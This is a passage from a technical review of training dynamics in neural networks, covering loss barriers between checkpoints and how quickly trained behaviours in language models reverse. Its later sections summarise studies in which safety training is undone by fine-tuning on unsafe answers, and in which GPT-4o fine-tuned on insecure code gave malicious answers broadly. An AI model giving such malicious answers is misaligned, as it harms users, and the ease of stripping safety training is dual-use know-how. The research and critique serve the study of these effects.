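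Even with plain SGD, the bracket becomes a weaker predictor over long runs because it describes the slope and curvature at the starting weights, and both change as the model trains. This explains the decline in the SGD column. How much small order effects build up over a run depends on the schedule. By Sweeney's estimate, if the data are reshuffled independently in each short stretch of training, the effects partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of stretches. If every stretch puts A before B, the total can grow in proportion to the number of stretches, as long as the local approximation holds.

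## What the loss landscape between checkpoints shows

The bracket vector describes the loss close to one set of weights, so it is of little use for comparing two finished checkpoints that lie far apart. Researchers compare those by blending the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each blend. If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier on the straight line between the checkpoints, but this doesn't show that moving a model from one to the other by some other path would be hard.

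### Measuring a loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be two checkpoints with the same architecture. A blend of them is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. This averages each weight with its counterpart and involves no training. The experimenter computes the loss L of each blend on the same examples, often at steps of 0.1 in α. The loss barrier is

barrier(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

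If it is close to zero, the checkpoints are linearly mode connected.

*Model Merging* (2026) states this definition for checkpoints whose losses are nearly equal. When the losses differ, the formula can give a barrier where there is no hump. For example, if the loss rises linearly from 0 at one checkpoint to 0.5 at the other, the highest loss on the line is 0.5 and the average of the two endpoint losses is 0.25, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.25. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by subtracting a weighted average, (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B), from the loss at each point, which gives a barrier of zero in this example.

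### A barrier that training can go around

Consider a network with two weights and the loss

L(u, v) = (u² + v² − 1)²

In a simple example, the loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. A path around the circle joins the same two points at zero loss. The two points are therefore mode connected, meaning that a continuous low-loss path joins them, but not linearly mode connected.

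Barriers also depend on distance. For two points on the circle separated by an angle φ, the barrier is sin⁴(φ/2), which is 1 for opposite points, 0.25 at 90 degrees and 0.004 at 30 degrees. Two checkpoints that have moved only a short way from a common start may have no barrier between them simply because they are close together.

With v held at zero, this loss is (u² − 1)², the one-weight loss that produced a hysteresis loop earlier, but letting v vary removes the loop. If the weights start on the left of the circle and the same tilt, −hu, is added, the resting point near u = −1 stops being a minimum as soon as h rises above zero, because the loss now curves downward in the v direction. Even a tiny disturbance then sends the weights around the circle to the right-hand side. In a slow sweep with a little noise, the weights change sides soon after h changes sign, whether h is rising or falling,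 so the loop has almost no width. Yet at h = 0 the straight line between the two sides still has a barrier of 1, so a barrier between two checkpoints is not evidence of hysteresis.

### Barriers between identical networks

Some loss barriers do not reflect a difference in behaviour. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can be set up to output its input x. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces the product with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that value by an outgoing weight. If both weights are 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other, the first outputs x for positive inputs and the second outputs x for negative inputs. Each outputs zero otherwise, so their sum is always x.

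Swapping the two neurons gives a network that computes the same function. But halfway between the two versions, every weight is zero, and so is every output. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This barrier is as high as the one across the circle.

A layer with n neurons has n! such orderings. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled 8,960 neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. The high similarity before the shuffle shows that post-training had left these neurons in their original places. Reordering is therefore a serious problem when comparing networks trained separately from scratch, but usually a smaller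 one when both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained model.

### What a shared start does

In 2018, two groups, led by Draxler and Garipov, found curved low-loss paths between trained image networks. Draxler's method starts with a straight line between two networks and moves a chain of points along it toward lower loss, as if springs joined them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that Garipov's two networks for ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the same pretrained model, so the ImageNet result does not cover independent training. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), Yao, Zhang and Tian found curved paths between independently trained image generators, and between small models that match images to text.

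A straight line between two networks' weights usually stays at low loss only if the networks share some training history. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained one network for k epochs, copied it, and finished training the copies on the same data in different orders. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on small image classifiers. The loss barrier between the copies fell rapidly as k increased and disappeared while k was still small compared with the full length of training, although data order still changed the final weights.

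Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, while models trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights. Methods that average or merge fine-tuned models rely on this connectivity. The result also suggests that, by default, A-then-B and B-then-A runs from the same well-trained checkpoint should end with little or no barrier between them.

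### Fine-tuned copies of BERT that split into groups

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found clear exceptions among text classifiers. All their models started from the same pretrained BERT. Within each task, the models differed only in random seed, which set the data order and, for two of the three tasks, the initial weights of the new output layer.

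The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on the standard test by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. A diagnostic test contained only pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the sentences share words but the second does not follow from the first.

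Juneja and colleagues interpolated between every pair of 100 models, using 512 ordinary validation examples. For each pair they recorded the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which also detects humps that comparing only the two endpoints would miss. They then sorted the models into two clusters using these values alone, and 12 models fell into the smaller one. They repeated this with 100 models for a task on paraphrased questions and with 48 models for a task on grammatical sentences.

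| Task | Usual test, larger cluster | Usual test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Paraphrase (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On entailment, the clusters differed by half a point on the usual test and by about 20 points on the diagnostic test. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster made more use of sentence structure, but they too scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They were also more prone to a different shortcut based on grammatical phrases. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary examples, so the researchers could find the two strategies without the diagnostic test.

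The other two tasks give weaker support. In the paraphrase task, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and the barriers were more closely related to the usual test score than to the diagnostic score. In the grammar task, the smaller cluster contained only one model. Distance between the weights also separated the entailment models very well, so the barriers may partly reflect how far apart the models were, as they do on the circle.

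The researchers also tracked the paraphrase models during training. Models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. Early differences therefore grew in most runs, which is direct evidence of path dependence, though not of hysteresis.

The clusters were not completely separate either. Juneja and colleagues took one entailment model from each strategy and found a curved path between them along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. Models along this path did worse on the diagnostic test than the generalising endpoint. Ordinary loss can therefore stay nearly constant along a path while generalisation changes a great deal.

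### What later work found

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained image classifiers to use different strategies. They trained some on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the correct label, and others on the same pictures without the box. Loss rose along the straight line between the two kinds of model, even after the researchers matched their neurons, but simple curved paths connected them at low loss. Lubana and colleagues conclude that two models that remain linearly disconnected after allowing for symmetries must rely on different features of the input.

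They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model linearly connected to its starting point, and may not remove its reliance on a misleading feature. A developer could fine-tune on clean data, see good scores, and still have a model that uses the misleading feature whenever it is available.

Pretraining probably affects how common such splits are. Juneja and colleagues repeated the entailment experiment with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and found no clear clusters. An Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, used this result to argue that fine-tuning is path dependent when pretraining stops well before convergence. Since large language models were typically pretrained on their data only once, it predicted that different fine-tuning runs would generalise differently.

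The RoBERTa result is weaker support than the post suggests. The clusters disappeared, but the barriers were about as large as those between the BERT models. RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differed somewhat from BERT's, so the length of pretraining was not the only change. *The Butterfly Effect* is better evidence for the general trend, because it found that barriers between fine-tuned image networks shrank with longer pretraining. The fine-tuning procedure also matters. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the barriers shrank and the strong clustering disappeared.

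### Matching large transformers

Reordering neurons is one of several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. In an attention head, which compares tokens by multiplying a "query" by a "key", an opposite change to the key weights can cancel any invertible change to the query weights. With suitable normalisation layers, one can also rotate the internal signal passed between layers, as long as the weights of every layer that reads or writes it are rotated to match. Theus and colleagues took these symmetries into account and found the first low- and zero-barrier lines between independently trained transformers, including small GPT-2 language models.

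*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to larger models and compared three ways of matching two networks. Weight matching makes their weights as similar as possible. Learned matching adjusts one network's symmetries by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line between the two. Li and Shen's dual matching adjusts both networks. The table gives the barriers for two sizes of the Pythia language model on Wikipedia text.

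| Method | 160 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Dual matching | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A rise of 4.60 in this loss cuts the probability the model assigns to the correct next token to about a hundredth of its former value, on a geometric average, and a rise of 0.23 cuts it by about a fifth. Most of the original barrier therefore came from the way each network happened to encode its function. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine the result. Because the method searches for a low-loss line, a remaining barrier may mean only that the search failed.

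These results concern independent pretraining runs. Wang's interpolations between base models and their post-trained versions are closer to sequential fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the instruction-tuned model to the base model, by 0.04 to 0.09 in total, with no hump between them. For Llama-3.2-1B it rose by 2.68, and for versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extensive further training on code or mathematics it rose by 6.7 to 7.8. This suggests that ordinary post-training keeps a model in the base model's loss valley, but a long enough stage can move it out.

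The large rises in loss call for caution. Wang interpolated the transformer blocks, and if the input and output layers kept the specialised model's values, the far end of the line was a hybrid rather than the base model. The paper's discussion also describes interpolation tests as future work, although an earlier section reports them. Even the flat lines cover only the prediction of Wikipedia text, so they do not show whether refusals or instruction following changed smoothly.

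*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) tested connectivity during sequential training. It trained language models on a series of tasks, some with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. At every stage, accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the GRPO model's weights and the evolution strategies model's weights. The test used only three blends between the endpoints and measured accuracy instead of loss, so it could have missed a narrow barrier.

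The choice of optimizer can also affect whether solutions are connected. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. They constructed a small two-layer network in which AdamW and Muon reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path can connect. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions compatible with a given optimizer form a single connected set. Small GPT-2 models had a large loss barrier on the straight line between them, but curved low-loss paths connected them whether or not they shared an optimizer, so they show no sign of the separation proven for the narrow network.

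A blend of two networks can also be more accurate than either one. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched the neurons of independently trained image classifiers and moved one network about a tenth of the way towards the other. In very wide networks, this raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. They call the effect a "mid-interpolation peak", but the peak is in accuracy, not loss, and lies near the endpoints. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no such gain. The barrier formula doesn't capture this effect because it uses only the worst point on the line between the networks.

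### Why a barrier cannot explain unequal switching costs

The barrier from θ_A to θ_B equals the barrier from θ_B to θ_A, because the line between them contains the same points and the endpoint losses have the same average in either direction. The barrier therefore cannot by itself explain why switching is harder in one direction. The weighted version is also symmetric.

The formula can also hide a difference between the two directions. Suppose θ_A has a loss of 0, θ_B has a loss of 0.5, and the loss between them peaks at 1. The loss has to rise by 1 to get from θ_A to θ_B but only by 0.5 to get back, yet the formula gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in both directions.

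This matters if the model has to cross the hump through gradient noise. In the simplest theory of such escapes, the average waiting time grows as e^(climb/T), where T is the strength of the noise. With T = 0.1, the two waiting times are proportional to e¹⁰ and e⁵, so escape from θ_A takes about 150 times as long, ignoring differences in curvature. The interpolation that gives the barrier also gives both climbs, so reporting them separately requires no extra computation.

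Measuring the climb from each checkpoint separately still assumes that the model descends the same loss in both directions, but a model moving from A to B descends B's loss, and on the way back it descends A's. θ_A may be a minimum of A's loss but lie on a slope of B's, so that the model has nothing to climb on its way to B. Switching can be harder in one direction without any barrier, as with the two parabolas from the first section, and equally hard in both directions with a barrier, as with the one-weight loss with two minima.

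A better measurement would track B's loss along the straight line from θ_A to θ_B, and A's loss along the same line from θ_B to θ_A. If only one of these losses rose and then fell along the way, that could explain why training is harder in one direction. This explanation would remain a hypothesis until someone trained the model in both directions, because training may not follow the straight line.

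### Low-loss paths that training does not take

On the circle, every point has zero loss and zero gradient. Gradient descent therefore does not move a network from (1, 0) towards (−1, 0), even though a flat path leads there. Di Carlo and colleagues found that noise can even push a network back along such a path.

Their explanation uses a loss with two weights,

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

The bottom of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The function g(y) gives the steepness of the valley's sides. Noise keeps knocking x away from zero, and its average square settles at T/g(y). The slope in the y direction is ½g′(y)x², where g′ is the rate at which g changes with y, so the average push on y is

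−½T g′(y)/g(y)

This points towards where the valley is wider. (The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) Noise therefore has the same effect as a valley floor of height ½T ln g(y), although the actual loss along the floor is zero.

If the steepness rises fourfold in one direction, a point on the path becomes half as likely as a point at the wide end. A real network has many steep directions, and if the steepness rises fourfold in 20 of them independently, the point becomes about a million times less likely.

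Di Carlo and colleagues built curved low-loss paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The curvature of the loss rose away from the endpoints, even where the loss itself was almost constant. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, returning the weights to the path at regular intervals. The networks drifted back towards the nearer endpoint, even where this slightly increased the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise drives the effect. Without the regular return to the path, the networks left it in other directions, so the experiment isolates one force and does not reproduce normal training.

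The same study measured curvature between copies of a network that had shared their first k epochs of training. Curvature still rose between the copies at some values of k where the loss barrier had disappeared. Two checkpoints can therefore have no loss barrier between them while noise still makes it unlikely that training will move one into the other's region.

A difference in curvature could also produce the asymmetry that the loss barrier cannot. If one endpoint lies in a wide region and the other in a narrow one, noise should make the wide region harder to leave. Di Carlo and colleagues did not test this for fine-tuning between two behaviours.

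### Testing A-then-B against B-then-A

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model on A then B, and another on B then A. A test for a loss barrier between them needs the same seed control as any other order experiment, since changing only the seed was enough to separate the BERT models. The developer should also check whether matching the neurons lowers the barrier, and report the losses on A and B separately. The endpoint losses are unequal because the two models trained last on different tasks, so the weighted formula is safer than the standard one.

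If the barrier remained clearly larger than the one between seeds, the developer would know that the order of training had put the models in regions that no straight low-loss line connects. The evidence from BERT and from Lubana and colleagues suggests it would be worth checking whether the models use different strategies on unusual inputs. The result would not show whether a curved low-loss path joins the models, or whether further training could follow one.

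If there is no barrier between the two models, blends of them also have low loss on the data tested, but the order of training may still have had an effect. In the two-weight example from the previous section, after training to convergence, the combined loss on both tasks is 0.065 at the A-then-B endpoint, 0.180 at the B-then-A endpoint and 0.061 halfway between them. There is no hump between the endpoints, yet the two orders left different errors on each task. (The standard formula would give a barrier of 0.058 here, but only because the endpoint losses are unequal.) Even when the line is flat, two models with matching scores may respond differently to the next stage of training.

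Neither result would reveal the switching cost in either direction, which only further training can measure.

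## What it costs to reverse a trained behaviour

Several groups have trained a language model into a behaviour and then out of it, and most found that the reversal took surprisingly little training. A quick reversal could mean that the model retains something of its earlier state, but the two parabolas in the first section showed that switching can take longer in one direction even without memory. Working out what a memoryless model would do helps to tell these explanations apart.

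### A model with no hidden memory

Suppose a model has two possible answers, A and B, and a single adjustable parameter z, called a logit. It answers B with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 means 50%. This probability determines z, so two models with the same probability of answering B are identical, even if they were trained differently.

Training on B lowers the loss −log σ(z). With very small steps, z rises at the rate 1 − σ(z), and the time it takes to get from z₀ to z₁ is

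(z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀))

Training on A follows the same formula with the signs of z reversed. The table shows a model that learns B, goes partway back towards A, and then learns B again.

| Training on | z at start | z at end | Probability of B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −4 | 2 | 2% to 88% | 13.4 |
| A | 2 | −2 | 88% to 12% | 11.3 |
| B again | −2 | 2 | 12% to 88% | 11.3 |

Reversal and relearning B each take 16% fewer units than the original training, but only because the model first started at −4 and the reversal stopped at −2, which left the later stages less distance to cover. The result depends heavily on where the reversal stops. Going from 2 back to −4 takes 60.5 units, 4.5 times as many as the original training, while going back only to 50% takes 2.9.

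Training on A also quickly undoes extra training on B. Raising z from 2 to 4 takes 49 units, because B's loss is nearly flat once the model almost always answers B. Training on A brings z from 4 back to 2 in 2.1 units, because A's loss is steep there.

A memoryless model can reverse quickly in either direction, almost regardless of how long the original training lasted. But two copies of it with the same score must respond identically to the same further training. If two copies start with different scores and receive the same reverse training, the higher-scoring copy can never fall below the other, because it must first pass through the other's starting score and then follow the same path. If an experiment finds that copies with equal scores respond differently, or that the higher-scoring copy falls below the other, it has found a difference that the score does not show, provided that seed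 noise and the optimizer's running averages cannot explain the result.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from the distribution of text learned in pretraining and spring back towards it when later training disturbs them. To explain this, they treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that assigns probability p to a passage can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a passage with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the compressed text. Ji and colleagues imagine one code for all the model's training data, with each dataset weighted by its size.

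Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small new dataset. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how many bits the code needs for D₁ and D₂, the theorem states that as D₃ grows,

dγ₂/dl ≈ −k · dγ₁/dl

with γ₂ rising and γ₁ falling. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, the new data change the fit to the alignment data a million times as much. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

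The theorem's factor of k is right, but both signs are wrong because the proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps. If the three datasets are unrelated, as the theorem assumes, adding D₃ makes the code slightly less specialised for D₁, which worsens the fit to D₁ and slightly improves the fit to D₂. For example, if there are eight possible answers and each dataset gives four of them a probability of 0.2 and the other four 0.05, with no relation between the datasets, then for k = 100, as l rises from zero, the loss on D₂ falls at a rate of 0.0053 and the loss on D₁ rises at a rate of 0.000053.

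The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training. It depends only on the size of each dataset, as if the model had trained on all of them at once, so it cannot show that a later stage will undo an earlier one. The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, splitting each dataset into three equal parts and saving a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, which they call inverse alignment. Training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three pairs of checkpoints for each model and dataset. The closest pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721, and the furthest apart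 was 0.2268 and 0.3229.

The results are consistent, but the two directions of fine-tuning fit different sets of answers. If an earlier checkpoint's answers are more predictable, a model can reach a lower loss on them without being any easier to retrain. For example, if the lowest achievable loss is 0.16 on one set and 0.20 on the other, two perfect fits would differ by 0.04.

A follow-up on Llama2-7B instead used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero for a perfect match, however unpredictable the answers are. For the first pair of checkpoints, it was 0.28 in the inverse direction and 0.46 in the forward direction. This largely answers the objection about predictability, but neither measure shows how much training it takes to reverse a behaviour.

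In the second, more informative experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on smaller amounts of its opposite. One task used positive and negative film reviews, and the other used safe and unsafe answers. Models with more training on the first behaviour began the second stage with higher scores for it, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

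Such overtaking is impossible in the one-logit model, so if the result is reliable, the longer first stage must have changed something besides the score. A separate measurement on the safety task supports the result. The researchers recorded how much opposite data each model needed before its KL divergence from the original model fell below 0.01. Llama2-7B needed 24% less after training on 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, and Gemma-2B needed 35% less, even though the longer training had moved both models further from the original. On film reviews, the pattern persisted when the negative reviews came first, and when the second stage used DPO or any of three other preference-training methods instead of SFT.

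Ji and colleagues also report that elasticity grows with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones showed a steeper initial drop and a slower decline afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same trend. But larger and better-trained models often learn any new behaviour from fewer examples, so a steeper drop may mean only that they learned the opposite behaviour faster. Measuring how quickly each model learns something unrelated would help separate the two explanations. The evidence on pretraining is also limited, since it comes from one small model and a 1.5-fold range of token counts.

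### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues explain reversal by the model's current outputs rather than the volume of its pretraining data. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt belongs to a chosen set, such as safe answers. Despite the score's name, the set can contain any answers, including harmful advice. They work out how a small SFT step changes S and divide the change into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own distribution of answers.

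The full formula includes a kernel, which records how much training on one token changes the logits of others. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and each logit changes independently (the "identity kernel"). The change in the score is then

ΔS ≈ ηS(1 − S) [ (q⁺ − q⁻)·p − S Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻)² ]

where p is the distribution of answers in the training data. The model's distribution over aligned answers, when it gives one, is q⁺, and its distribution over the other answers is q⁻. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other ones. The remaining terms are the rebound force. The sums of squares measure narrowness: the sum is 1 if a single answer has all the probability, and 0.1 if ten answers share it equally.

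Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it always uses the same aligned answer, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If its aligned answers are also spread over ten possibilities, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The rebound force is therefore about eleven times as strong when the model has only one aligned answer.

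With only one aligned and one non-aligned answer, both sums are 1, and the formula describes the one-logit model, apart from a factor of two in its speed. A rebound force therefore does not require memory. It also never acts alone, since training a model on a perfect sample of its own outputs produces a driving force that exactly cancels it. The formula does not depend on the pretrained model. If q⁺ and q⁻ are equally narrow, the rebound force pushes the score towards 50%, whatever the score was after pretraining.

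To test the theory, Huang and colleagues gave base models a short warm-up on general instructions, trained them towards safe answers for varying numbers of steps, then trained them on unsafe answers. The safety score quickly fell back to its baseline, however long the safe training had lasted. The same thing happened when the models learned harmful advice first and benign advice second, and also with film reviews, whichever sentiment came first. Each result came from three seeds.

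These results can be explained without hidden memory. Training the one-logit model from −2 to 2 takes 11.3 units, and returning it to −2 takes another 11.3. Training it from −2 to 4 takes 60.5 units, but returning it to −2 takes only 13.4. The first stage is about five times as long, yet reversing it takes only 19% more training. The comparison with the experiments is loose because they used AdamW, which enlarges small gradients and so weakens the slowdown near certainty. But it shows that a short return after long training is not, by itself, evidence of a special attraction to the original state.

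The effect of narrow data is harder to explain with the one-logit model, which predicts that models with the same safety score will respond the same way to the same further training. Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe responses to the same harmful prompts. The narrowest repeated one fixed refusal, the next used ten refusal sentences, the third used safe answers from another model, and the most diverse rewrote those answers in ten styles. In the second stage, they trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Among models with the same safety score, those first trained on narrower data lost their safety faster with either dataset.

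The experiment does not establish that narrowness was the cause. The two narrowest sets contain one-sentence refusals and the others contain full answers, so diversity probably increased along with length. Alpaca had also been used in the warm-up, so training on it again partly restored the conditions of an earlier stage. The researchers did not measure the two forces directly, which would be impractical in a large model, and they describe their results as consistent with the theory.

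The simple formula also doesn't explain one of their findings. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores in the first stage, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a stronger rebound. But if the training data match q⁺, narrower data also strengthen the driving force, and the net push stays positive until S reaches 1. The lower scores must depend on interactions that the identity kernel leaves out, or on something else, such as how well a fixed refusal generalises across prompts.

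### Whether the two accounts compete

Ji and Huang disagree on at least one result. Ji's group varied the number of examples and found faster reversal after more initial training, whereas Huang's varied the number of steps and found fast reversal after any amount. Huang's formula can accommodate both results. Longer training may narrow the range of the model's aligned answers, which would strengthen the rebound and could let a higher-scoring model overtake a lower-scoring one. Without this narrowing, there is no reason to expect this overtaking.

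The two accounts are largely compatible. A model's pretraining could determine which answers it produces easily, while its fine-tuning data determine how concentrated its current answers are. They differ on what happens once the score has returned to baseline. If fine-tuning simply wears off, the model's whole distribution should return with the score. Huang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by measuring the log-probability it gave to the safe answers from the first stage. Before that stage, the average was about −1.38 per token. After the model was trained into the safe behaviour and back out of it, with the safety score back at baseline, the average was between −1.15 and −1.04. The distribution had therefore not returned with the score, which fits the faster relearning described in the first section.

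That is evidence against a complete return, although a partial pull towards pretraining could still exist. A more direct test would take a behaviour that the pretrained model shows 90% of the time, train it down to 50%, and then continue training on unrelated data. Elasticity predicts a rise back towards 90%. In the identity-kernel formula, if aligned and non-aligned answers are equally narrow, the rebound force at 50% is zero, so the score should stay there unless the new data favour one kind of answer. Both groups mostly used behaviours for which the two accounts predict movement in the same direction.

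### Undoing emergent misalignment

Reversal can also be useful, for example in cases of emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a little further training removes most of this behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, the rate of misaligned answers on their main test was 0.1%, due to a single ambiguous answer. (They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 batches of four would be 140.) Training on correct health advice instead left a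 rate of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

The first dataset had 6,000 examples, but fewer might have produced the same misalignment score. As in the one-logit model, much of a long first stage can produce changes that barely affect the score and take little training to undo. The ratio of 6,000 to 120 therefore doesn't show that realignment needs 50 times fewer examples than misalignment.

The 35-step figure also applies only to the 44-prompt main test. On a broader set of misaligned behaviours, every rate fell, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. After realignment, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour, while data from the original domain do more to reverse the training that caused it.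 They also warn that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misalignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later repeated the cycle to look for hysteresis and found an ordinary explanation for much of the apparent effect. They used 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA in two sequences: risky, safe, risky and safe, risky, safe. At regular intervals they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

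In the first runs, training on risky answers sharply increased misalignment, and about 40 safe examples removed most of it. The model then stayed aligned when training on the risky data resumed. Taken alone, these runs suggest that misalignment is easy to remove and that realignment gives lasting protection.

The researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again when they trained it on risky data again. They concluded that the difference in length largely explained the apparent speed of realignment, and found similar trends with medical advice.

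Length could have this effect in several ways. Forty long answers contain more training tokens than 40 short ones, so counting examples understates how much training realignment takes. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, which the judge might rate as safer. Rao and colleagues do not separate these possibilities. They also observed smaller gradients during the safe phases and suggest that the model resists misalignment, but averaging over more tokens can shrink noisy gradients without such resistance.

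Their result needs replication, since it comes mainly from one model and one dataset, and they report no repeated seeds. Even so, it means that a comparison of two directions should match answer lengths, or at least report the number of tokens as well as examples. It does not show that OpenAI's rapid realignment was also due to length.

### Raising and lowering β in DPO

Pollanen tested reversal by changing a training setting while keeping the preference data the same. The route that passed through β = 0.02 before reaching β = 0.01 ended with a lower average logic margin over five seeds (−0.12) than the direct route (+0.29). The margin is the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, adjusted for length.

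Other abilities also declined on the indirect route. The margin for following format instructions fell from −0.76 to −1.02 (p = 0.021), and the margin for resisting false claims fell from −0.75 to −1.71, although the second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.109). For logic, the earlier p = 0.032 came from a paired t-test. A rank-based test, which makes weaker assumptions, gave p = 0.0625. All five seeds moved in the same direction, which produces the lowest p-value this test can give with five pairs, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

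Only 14 questions covered all the abilities, so a single one can decide the result for logic. In a separate run at β = 0.01, the margins on the three logic questions were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the average was slightly positive even though two of the answers were wrong. A change of 1.23 on one question could produce the 0.41 gap between the routes.

The unequal step counts noted earlier could also explain the lower margins. The indirect route did not start from a model that had settled at β = 0.01, so it did not strictly return to an earlier condition.

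Pollanen interprets the outcome as lasting damage from high "alignment pressure", but the label is doubtful because a larger β normally strengthens the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, describe that objective as maximising reward while the penalty keeps the model close to its reference copy.

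The DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), shows the effect, where Δ is how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. This is the one-logit loss with z = βΔ. To reach z = 2, Δ must grow to 200 if β is 0.01, but only to 100 if β is 0.02. A larger β therefore reaches the same loss with a smaller departure from the reference. It also makes the initial gradient larger, which could count as pressure early in training, but AdamW removes much of that difference by rescaling the gradients. Pollanen's paper is inconsistent on this point. It equates a larger β with more pressure, but also suggests that at high β the KL term may dominate and constrain the updates. On the standard interpretation, the indirect route first constrained the model more tightly to the reference, then relaxed that constraint.

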